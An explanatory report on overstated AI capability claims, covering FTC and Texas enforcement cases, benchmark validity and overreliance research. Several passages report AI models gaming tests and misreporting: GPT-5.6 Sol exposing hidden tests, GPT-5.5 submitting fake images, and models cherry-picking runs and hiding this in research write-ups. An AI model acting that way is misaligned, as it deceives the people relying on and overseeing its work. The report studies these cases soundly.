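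The two counts in the FTC's complaint required different evidence. The first alleged that the comparison with a human lawyer was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so the lack of testing could be enough on its own. The second alleged that DoNotPay's claims were false because the website check could not do what the company advertised and the subscription lacked some of the listed features.

DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order, which the FTC made final in January 2025 by a vote of 5–0, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a lawyer, accountant, architect, doctor or other professional unless it has adequate evidence. The order defines this as tests or other evidence that draw on professional expertise, that qualified people have evaluated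 objectively, and that the profession accepts as reliable.

The order allows DoNotPay to make the claim again with a better product and proper tests, and does not declare that software cannot do legal work. The complaint describes customers' complaints and a lack of testing but gives no measured error rate, so it provides little evidence of how good the service was on average.

### Workado's 98 per cent

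Workado sold a detector meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised an accuracy of over 98 per cent across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The FTC alleged that the developers of the underlying model had trained or tuned it to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy. In testing, the detector was about 53 per cent accurate on non-academic AI-generated text.

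In the FTC's April 2025 announcement, the director of its consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The comparison is only partly justified. As the analysis describes it, the 53 per cent figure is the share of AI-written texts that the detector recognised, and it leaves out how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing. If it flagged 53 of 100 AI texts and 53 of 100 human ones, a positive result would be worthless. If it flagged only two of the human texts, 53 of the 55 flagged texts would be AI-written, although the detector would still miss almost half of the AI texts. Its overall accuracy would be far below 98 per cent in either case.

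The FTC also objected that Workado's evidence did not match its advertising. A good score on academic essays could have supported a claim about academic essays, but Workado advertised that it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries to develop the detector, to make it more accurate for the average user. The FTC later finalized the order by a vote of 3–0. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence and notify eligible customers. The proposed order also required it to post a description of the evidence on its product pages within a day of making such a claim. That would let customers compare the test with their own use before they pay, which few buyers of AI tools can do.

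### Air AI's replacement for sales staff

Air AI sold software that made telephone calls. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), filed in an Arizona federal court that August, quotes the company's claim that the software "can do the entire job of a full time agent". Air AI advertised calls of 10 to 40 minutes in a human-sounding voice, "infinite memory" and no need for management. One of its videos contrasted an "average rep", who takes holidays and burns out, with an AI that does neither. A customer could supposedly hire 100,000 of these AI reps at the tap of a button.

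The FTC alleged that some customers never received the software and that for others it often failed at basic tasks, such as calling businesses, booking appointments, recording email addresses and answering questions accurately. Customers had to write an answer for every question a caller might ask. One customer spent months building an agent to describe a few house plans for a construction company. The agent read out parts of the script it was not supposed to say, hung up on people and made up answers to questions the script did not cover. He decided he could not show it to the client.

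The FTC selected these customer accounts for its lawsuit against Air AI, and they do not show how often the software failed. The software's performance was also only part of the case, and much of the complaint is about promised earnings and refunds that customers did not get. Air AI charged up to $30,000 for a package of coaching and software, and up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the technology. The FTC put customers' total losses at roughly $19 million.

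The FTC's proposed settlement includes an $18 million judgment, most of it suspended because the defendants could not pay. They would pay $50,000, and the order would ban them from selling business opportunities once a judge signed it. Even then, customers who had borrowed money to buy the software would recover very little.

### Pieces Technologies and the Texas hospitals

State governments can bring similar cases. Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sold software that summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found such figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

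Pieces denied this. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* quotes the company as saying that the state's press release "misrepresents" the agreement, and the company told HIPAA Journal that it had accurately stated its hallucination rate. The settlement imposed no financial penalty. The word "found" in the state's announcement therefore refers to an investigator's conclusion that the company disputes and no court has tested. The announcement also gives no error rate to compare with the advertised one.

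Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries, and find no severe errors, to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one severe error per 100,000, as advertised (0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.05). Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by then, which was enough for such a test, but somebody would have had to compare a large sample with the patients' records. The result would also depend on what counted as "severe". A summary that leaves out an allergy might count as an omission under one scheme and a severe error under another.

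The agreement requires Pieces to clearly disclose its accuracy measures and any known or reasonably foreseeable harms from its products, and bars it from making unsubstantiated claims about the products' accuracy (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) adds that the company must define each measure and explain how it calculates the result, or hire an independent auditor. Such a definition is more useful to a hospital than a small number with no clear meaning. The terms run until 2029, although the state can release Pieces from them earlier.

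### Legal research tools and invented citations

Vendors of legal research software also made strong claims about hallucination, and in this case outside researchers tested them. After ChatGPT began giving lawyers fictitious cases, some of which ended up in court filings, established legal publishers offered AI tools that worked from their own databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, told customers that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

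These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. They search a database for relevant documents, then give the passages they find to a language model, which writes an answer with links to them. This makes an invented case much less likely. But the search can return a case from the wrong jurisdiction or one that a higher court has overruled, and the model can misread a real case.

In 2024 Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested AI legal research tools on more than 200 legal questions for their paper *Hallucination-Free?*. Some questions were ordinary research queries, and others contained a false premise, such as one that asked why a judge had dissented when she had joined the majority. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions,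 Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33 per cent, and GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, on 43 per cent.

Both vendors objected. Thomson Reuters said its own tests, based on actual customer use, showed accuracy of about 90 per cent. LexisNexis said it had promised genuine linked citations, not perfect answers. The Stanford and Thomson Reuters results may be compatible, because the Stanford questions were deliberately hard and a tool should do better on routine ones. But outsiders could examine the Stanford questions, while they had to take Thomson Reuters' figure on trust.

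LexisNexis's response depends on the difference between express and implied claims. If every link led to a real case, the express claim was true. But a busy lawyer could still easily take "hallucination-free" to mean that the tool's answer was right, and a real case cited for something it does not hold is harder to spot than an invented one.

The 2024 error rates are out of date, since the vendors have replaced the models behind these products several times. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of three specialist legal research tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without AI. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist tools, but they were better at citing suitable authorities. The results weaken any argument that compares AI tools with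 a lawyer who makes no mistakes. They cannot settle the dispute between the Stanford researchers and LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, because neither company took part. The test also predates the models on sale in December 2026.

### Where enforcement stands

A change in federal AI policy in 2025 led the FTC to set aside one of its earlier orders. Rytr sold a writing assistant whose features included generating customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that this feature gave users the means to deceive people, and the company accepted an order not to offer it. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past orders that might burden innovation. That December the FTC voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside, saying that the complaint had not described a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

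The Rytr case was about what users might do with the tool. The FTC had not accused the company of exaggerating how well the tool worked, so the reversal did not change the rules on substantiating claims. When it announced the reversal, the agency promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the result as a "dual approach", with less enforcement against the technology and continued action against deceptive claims about it.

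In May 2026 the FTC accused Cox Media Group and two smaller firms of selling an AI service called "Active Listening", which supposedly picked up conversations from people's smart devices and used them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to anyone, and the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. If so, this was an extreme case of AI washing, since the advertised AI did not exist. The firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000, and the FTC made the orders final in August.

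DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the action it describes as the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. Seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses, so a firm that sells only to professionals cannot assume it is safe from FTC action. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen such cases in 2025 alone. The two counts presumably differ because AI washing has no official definition. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also brought cases since 2024 against investment advisers that misrepresented their use of AI.

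In July 2026 the FTC published a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It is mainly about companies that steer their AI systems' answers towards ideological or other aims without telling users. The FTC argues that this can deceive users, who expect an AI system to try to be accurate. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, such steering could include changes a company makes to comply with a state law, and the FTC's example is Colorado's AI Act. The FTC argued in its announcement that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict.

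The draft's treatment of ordinary errors matters more to sellers of professional tools. The FTC accepts that AI makes mistakes and that a wrong answer is not in itself deceptive. A company may still deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. DiResta also notes that a warning has to be prominent enough to change what users expect, which a line in the terms of service would not do. A vendor could therefore sell a legal research tool that gets one question in six wrong, as long as it did not lead lawyers to expect only one error in a thousand.

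In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. They want the FTC to withdraw the draft and concentrate on protecting consumers. The public comment period ended on 31 July. At the end of September, the conservative site Townhall reported a new inquiry in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* (Bolt, 2026). The article described the inquiry's purpose as accountability and consumer safety, which could cover far more than advertising.

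### Why the cases cannot show how common overclaiming is

Thirteen FTC cases in about two years could come from a market with 13 offenders or several thousand. The agency has limited staff and chooses its targets, with good reason to favor those where the evidence is clear or customers have lost a lot of money. NAD also chose to review Microsoft's advertising, as part of routine monitoring. These companies are not a random sample of AI tool sellers, so the proportion of bad claims among them cannot be used to estimate the proportion in the market.

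The selection probably makes the typical seller look worse than it is, because it favours blatant cases, such as a service that was advertised as listening but did not. It also misses exaggerations that customers never notice, which probably makes the problem look smaller. A hospital, for example, can more easily tell that a summary is missing than that one in 500 contains a serious error.

Exact claims are easier to challenge than vague ones. Workado advertised a number that testing could disprove, while OpenAI's boast about GPT-6 Astra's judgment gives a reviewer much less to measure. Companies that have never faced a case may have better evidence than DoNotPay had, or their advertisements may just be vaguer.

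A settlement is uncertain evidence against a company, which may settle because the allegations are true or because a trial would cost more than the payment. A long lawsuit would probably cost more than the $193,000 DoNotPay paid. The cases also lag behind the products. The FTC captured DoNotPay's advertisements in 2023 and made its order final in January 2025, by which time the models available to such a service had improved considerably.

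## Test scores and demonstrations as proof of professional skill

A seller that has never tested its own product can still advertise the scores of the model inside it. Most AI companies announce a new model with a list of results on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which people score and compare models. Suppose a law firm reads that its contract-review tool runs on a model that scored 90 per cent on a test of legal reasoning, and concludes that the tool can review its contracts. The conclusion depends on four premises:

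1. The test's tasks are a fair sample of the job's tasks.
2. The scoring rewards work that a client would accept.
3. The model did not see the test questions, or close copies of them, in training.
4. The tool works as well in the firm's setting as it did in the test.

### How the premises fail and how to check them

Benchmark tasks are rarely a fair sample of a job. Hong and colleagues point out that test makers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, with little regard for how people perform. The choice of tasks can also distort measures of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents a speed-up that came mostly from tests of programming and mathematics, so models may have improved more slowly at other work. A law firm can check how well a test matches its work by listing what its lawyers did last month and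 counting the hours spent on tasks like those in the test. If those tasks took 30 per cent of the hours, the other 70 per cent of the work is untested, even if a model gets a perfect score.

A test score is misleading when a model can earn points without doing the work. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task the model slipped code into its interim submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR warned that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these attempts. To check the scoring, people who normally accept or reject such work can grade a sample without knowing who or what produced it.

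Test questions also leak into training data, which *Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) calls a common problem. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten that were published before its training data ended and none of ten recent ones. The best check is to test the model on new questions of the same difficulty, either written after its training data ended or kept private. A large drop in score suggests that the model had memorised answers.

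A test score can't capture all the ways a user's setting differs from the test. Moss and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals, including a physician, an accountant and a legal manager, and found that the tools missed much of the context of their jobs, which left users with extra work. Benchmark questions usually include everything needed to answer them, but a real contract may depend on an unrecorded phone call. A firm can check how a product handles its work only by running that product on its own files.

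Outsiders often lack the information to test any of these premises. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart announced Epoch AI's verdicts on eight benchmarks. Epoch had verified one, found three flawed and could not judge the other four because their makers had published too little.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known professional test score for an AI model is GPT-4's on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI announced on 14 March 2023 that the model had passed with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Examination, which most US states use to license lawyers and which combines multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10 per cent.

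A percentile gives the share of some group that a score beats, so it changes with the group. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), traced OpenAI's figure to what appeared to be score tables from February sittings in Illinois. Most new graduates take the exam in July, and many of the February candidates are retaking it after failing. Martínez estimated where the same score would stand in other groups:

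| Comparison group | Whole exam | Written parts |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | no estimate |
| July candidates | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time candidates | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

Most of the drop between the last two rows comes from excluding the candidates who failed. Suppose that GPT-4 outscores 62 of 100 first-time candidates, and that 27 of the 100 fail. GPT-4 outscores all 27, because its score is above the pass mark. Among the 73 who pass, it therefore outscores 35, or 48 per cent.

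OpenAI's statement was roughly true of the February candidates, but most readers would have assumed a comparison with typical new lawyers. A client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer would care most about the last row, since people who fail the exam cannot practise. Martínez also questioned the essay scores, because the researchers who graded the essays had not followed the official procedure, but he reproduced the multiple-choice result. His analysis greatly lowers the claimed rank but gives little reason to doubt that GPT-4 could pass.

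Even a correct percentile on the bar exam would not establish that GPT-4 has a lawyer's professional skills. The exam tests legal knowledge and writing under time pressure. Human candidates who do well on it have usually also spent three years at law school, so examiners can assume they have many other abilities, such as knowing when to ask the client a question, but nobody can assume this of a language model. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for bar exam questions and reported no overlap, but it looked for matching strings of text, which would miss a paraphrase.

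Later models have made the dispute over GPT-4's rank outdated. Sceptics who still cite its 15th percentile for essays are describing a model from early 2023. In 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland's law school gave OpenAI's o3 eight of the school's final exams, and its grades ranged from B to A+, with three A+s. But these grades also come from exams, so they don't establish that o3 can do the work clients pay lawyers for.

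### Staged and selected demonstrations

A video of a tool doing real work shows viewers the task and the result, but not the failed attempts. If a tool succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time and the company films five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. The company can then publish a genuine recording of the tool succeeding at a task it usually fails. Editing can mislead viewers further by cutting out delays or human help.

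Google edited a demonstration in this way when it launched its Gemini models on 6 December 2023. In a six-minute video, a person drew a duck, hid a ball under a cup and played rock, paper, scissors, while Gemini appeared to watch and talk about it in real time. Google told Bloomberg that it had used typed prompts and still images from the footage. A Google blog post published with the video gave some of the prompts. For rock, paper, scissors, Google had shown the model pictures of the three hand positions together and added a hint that it was a game. In the video, Gemini seemed to recognise the game from the moving hand without a hint.

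In the description under the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers, but it did not mention the still images or typed prompts. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, replied that all the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". This is a fair defence of the answers, but not of the speed or the spoken conversation, which were the most impressive parts. In 2025 Google released a version of its Gemini app that talks with users about what their phone's camera shows, so the video was a reasonable forecast, although Google had presented it as a demonstration.

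The start-up Cognition launched Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer", with a video in which Devin took on a paid job from Upwork, a freelancing site. The next month Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job advertisement. The customer had asked for instructions on how to run an image-recognition model on Amazon's cloud service. Devin ran the model itself instead, and some of the errors it fixed on screen were in code it had just written. Brown did the task in about 36 minutes, while the timestamps in the video suggested that Devin had taken hours.

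Cognition promoted Devin as an engineer, but reported that it had resolved only 79 of 570 problems, or 13.9 per cent, on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults. This was still a large advance on the best earlier system, which had resolved about 2 per cent without help. In January 2025 three programmers at the research company Answer.AI published a trial of 20 tasks in which Devin succeeded at three, failed at 14 and had unclear results on three. In a review that November, Cognition described Devin as strong at understanding large bodies of code but "junior at execution". It also reported that customers now merged 67 per cent of Devin's proposed changes into their software, up from 34 per cent a year earlier. Some of this rise may come from customers learning which jobs to give it.

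Coding agents have improved greatly since then, but unevenly. OpenAI's November 2026 figures on its own researchers, the source of the 46 per cent success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, also break the work down by type. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A company could therefore make an honest video of one kind of task that doesn't show how agents perform on the other.

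### Tests built from paid work

Since 2025 several groups have tried to satisfy the first two premises by building tests from work that people had been paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's version with a human professional's, without knowing which was which.

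At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The experts agreed with one another only about 71 per cent of the time, but the rise is large enough to hold up despite considerable noise in the grading. OpenAI acknowledged that each task came with full instructions and allowed a single attempt, so the test leaves out much of the work of finding out what a client wants.

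The Remote Labor Index (RLI), on which Fable 5 reached about 16 per cent, is much harder. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes its design. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the data company Scale AI collected the index's 240 projects, together worth more than $144,000, from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, and the median one took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files.

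Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as the next model, Opus 4.8 (8.3 per cent), and GPT-5.5 came third with 6.3 per cent. The comparison slightly favours Fable 5, because CAIS let it spend up to $150 per project and the others up to $50, to allow for its higher price. US export controls also interrupted the test after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6 per cent, still well ahead of Opus 4.8.

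CAIS also tried replacing the human judges with AI ones. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8 by about two and a half. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of its work, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. Many cheaper benchmarks rely on AI judges, so a reader should find out who did the grading before comparing scores.

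Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include APEX-Agents, a test closer to office work. Agents use Google's office software to complete investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that would take a person several hours. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5 per cent, give or take 4.7 points, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 73.5 and Fable 5.1 at 68.6. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the top two means little. Mercor publishes the test data, which lets outsiders inspect the tasks but makes the tasks more likely to end up in training data. Mercor also supplies AI companies with experts to help train models, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure professional skill.

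### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programming is the easiest place to compare automatic scoring with professional judgment, because benchmarks such as SWE-bench use bugs from public software projects whose maintainers can still be asked to review an AI's changes. A change passes the benchmark if the project's automated tests succeed. Maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other parts working.

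In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives code quality and breaches of convention as the reasons. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted, so some of their rejections were a matter of taste or mood. METR's estimate of one half accounts for this.

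If an agent passes the tests on 70 per cent of problems and maintainers would accept half of those changes, its useful success rate is 35 per cent. The true drop is probably smaller, because METR did not let the agents read comments on a rejected change and try again, as a human programmer would. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Even so, passing the tests was weak evidence that a maintainer would accept the work without revision.

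### Why the scores differ so widely

Fable 5 completed about 16 per cent of the RLI projects in the same year that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83 per cent of GDPval comparisons. Both results can be right because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. Many RLI projects end in a video, a building plan or a 3D object, and the agent has to operate specialist software and notice when the result looks wrong. In programming, longer jobs are usually harder for AI, but according to 新智元 this pattern did not hold on the RLI. The type of work seems to matter more there than the hours it takes.

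The tests also set different standards for success. A GDPval judge picks the better of two documents, so the AI's version can win despite a mistake if the human's is duller or has a worse one. An RLI judge decides whether a client would pay for the work. Epoch AI, in a trial in its own office, gave credit for each criterion the work met, so the best models could score 65 per cent without producing anything Epoch would have accepted.

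A seller can truthfully advertise a tool's partial-credit score even if the tool meets every requirement in a much smaller share of projects. A tool that meets each of a project's ten requirements 90 per cent of the time has an average score of 90 per cent, but if its errors are independent, it meets all ten in only about 35 per cent of projects (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). In practice, errors tend to cluster in hard projects, which makes the gap smaller.

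It is risky to treat every ten-point rise in a benchmark score as the same amount of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a small difference in score may reflect a huge difference in ability or hardly any. For a law firm, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent may change nothing if a lawyer has to reread everything in either case, while a rise from 98 to 99.9 per cent might let the firm stop the rereading.

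### METR's longer tasks and Epoch AI's research test

METR's time horizon was an attempt to give scores a unit that people could understand. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* after timing people with relevant expertise on the same tasks as the models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the resulting graph as a sign that models will soon replace many office workers.

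METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated" by February, meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. Cotra says this made the estimates very imprecise because the set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long a person would need for them instead of timing anyone.

Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks for the November 2026 update. But Faisal reports that most of the human completion times behind its week-long horizon are still estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on test tasks is slow and expensive. If METR's estimates are too high, the horizon is too long by the same proportion. The steep upward trend is harder to attribute to bad estimates, since they would have to become steadily worse to produce it.

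The models did poorly on judgment in the update but showed some progress. METR's staff could not use any of the evaluations the models designed, but they rated the work of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR had too few judgment tasks to say how fast this ability was improving. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks in comments relayed by Newsroom America and was not surprised that the models fell short on them.

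Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out a whole research project, inventing a method for improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026: *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch cut off their internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors to come up with ideas, run experiments and write up the results.

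On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. It also slowed training, and with equal training time the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When their methods failed, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of several will look like progress even if the method does nothing. With ten runs and normally distributed scores, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

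The write-ups also described methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or came from earlier work. Few individual statements were false, so this kind of error is hard to catch by checking facts. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, and that this reduces the value of delegating it. They could not tell whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent.

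The test was easier and less informative for newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it in the write-up, and also searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the human result, so implementing a known idea was also difficult. Epoch's experiment covered a single invention, and another might have suited the models better. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar evidence from two case studies, in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

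A month before Epoch's report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Epoch's result does not contradict OpenAI's claim, because Epoch's agents had to find the idea themselves and worked without direction. However, the definition includes no success rate, so a system that finished one such task in five might qualify.

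### Why a fixed test can understate a tool

People who build with these models often reply that benchmarks understate what the models can do. A typical test gives a model one set of instructions and one attempt, while a practised user rewrites the instructions, supplies examples and asks the model to redo poor work. Martínez found a small example of this in the bar exam study, where GPT-4 scored higher on multiple-choice questions when given worked examples with reasoning than when given the question alone.

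Software around the model can have a larger effect. For the 2026 RLI tests, CAIS added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. This agent opened the files, checked them against the brief and returned them for correction until it accepted them or the budget ran out. According to CAIS, this loop is why extra spending produced better work. An office that gives the same model a single prompt will therefore probably get worse results.

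The reply is strongest when the scores are old. GDPval's best result rose by 35 points in about six months, and Anthropic has released two successors to Fable 5 since CAIS tested it. The reply is weaker as a defence of an untested product, because writing good instructions takes an expert's time, and nobody can know how much they will help with a particular job without measuring it. A firm that has already marked up its old contracts for one trial can rerun the test on each new version in an afternoon, as long as it never uploads the answers.

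## How product design leads users to expect competence

Few firms mark up old contracts to test a tool. Most users judge it by its answers and interface, so they rely on design cues. These are features of a product or its answers that people read as signs of competence. A list of sources or a confident tone can raise perceived capability without changing measured capability.

A cue such as clear writing is good evidence that an answer is right only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose 80 of a trainee's 100 memos are sound. She writes clearly in 90 per cent of the sound memos but in only 30 per cent of the others, because people tend to write badly about things they have misunderstood. That makes 72 clear, sound memos and 6 clear, unsound ones, so a partner who reads a clear memo can be 92 per cent confident in it (72 ÷ 78). Now suppose a generative tool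 is also right 80 per cent of the time but writes clearly whether it is right or wrong. A clear answer from the tool still has only an 80 per cent chance of being right, so a partner who trusts it as much as a clear memo from the trainee will be 12 percentage points too confident.

Ibrahim and colleagues sort the influences on overreliance into model, system and user factors. Model factors are features of the generated text, such as human-like language, expressions of certainty and agreement with the user. System factors are features of the product around the model, including its interface and any explanations it displays. User factors include limited time, past experience and cognitive biases. The categories overlap, since a company can change a chatbot's tone by retraining the model or by adding a hidden instruction to the product.

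### Confident wording and long answers

In conversation, people expect a speaker who is unsure to admit it, so a plain statement sounds confident. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested whether users carry this expectation over to AI. They showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI agent's answer, and asked them to decide whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. Participants relied on the agent nearly 90 per cent of the time when it began with words such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it began with a plain opening such as "The answer is". When it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time.

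Models in 2023 seldom expressed doubt unless someone asked them to. When nine of them were asked to state how certain they were, 47 per cent of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy throughout, players made the right decision 97 per cent of the time. In another group, Marvin gave five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and its wording was reliable after that. Those players made the right decision in only 86 per cent of the later rounds. Players who instead saw five needlessly doubtful answers recovered completely. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the groups were small, the task was trivia, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones. The similarity between the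 results for plain and certain wording is strong enough to take seriously.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal probabilities, which users normally never see. These probabilities can serve as an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. The researchers gave 301 people 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

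The models' internal estimates contained information about their reliability that their prose did not convey. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, these estimates rated the right answer higher 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated it higher only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

Researchers varied the length of the explanations that some participants read. Participants had more confidence in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least in a bare answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The extra words did not help participants judge the answers. They favoured the right answer in 54 per cent of pairs with long explanations and 57 per cent with the bare answer, a difference that could easily be chance.

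Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but this finding is weaker. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only about half of them right. Someone with a reasonable idea of how well a chatbot answers ordinary questions would have looked overconfident in this test. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of length, but expertise might reduce that effect. Most participants knew little about the subjects, whereas a tax lawyer can check a long explanation of tax law for mistakes, though less easily when it covers a foreign tax system.

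Expressions of doubt can lower users' confidence in an AI system's answers, depending on the wording. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. All could consult other sources, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For two groups, a randomly chosen half of these answers included a hedge. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", made participants agree with the system less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

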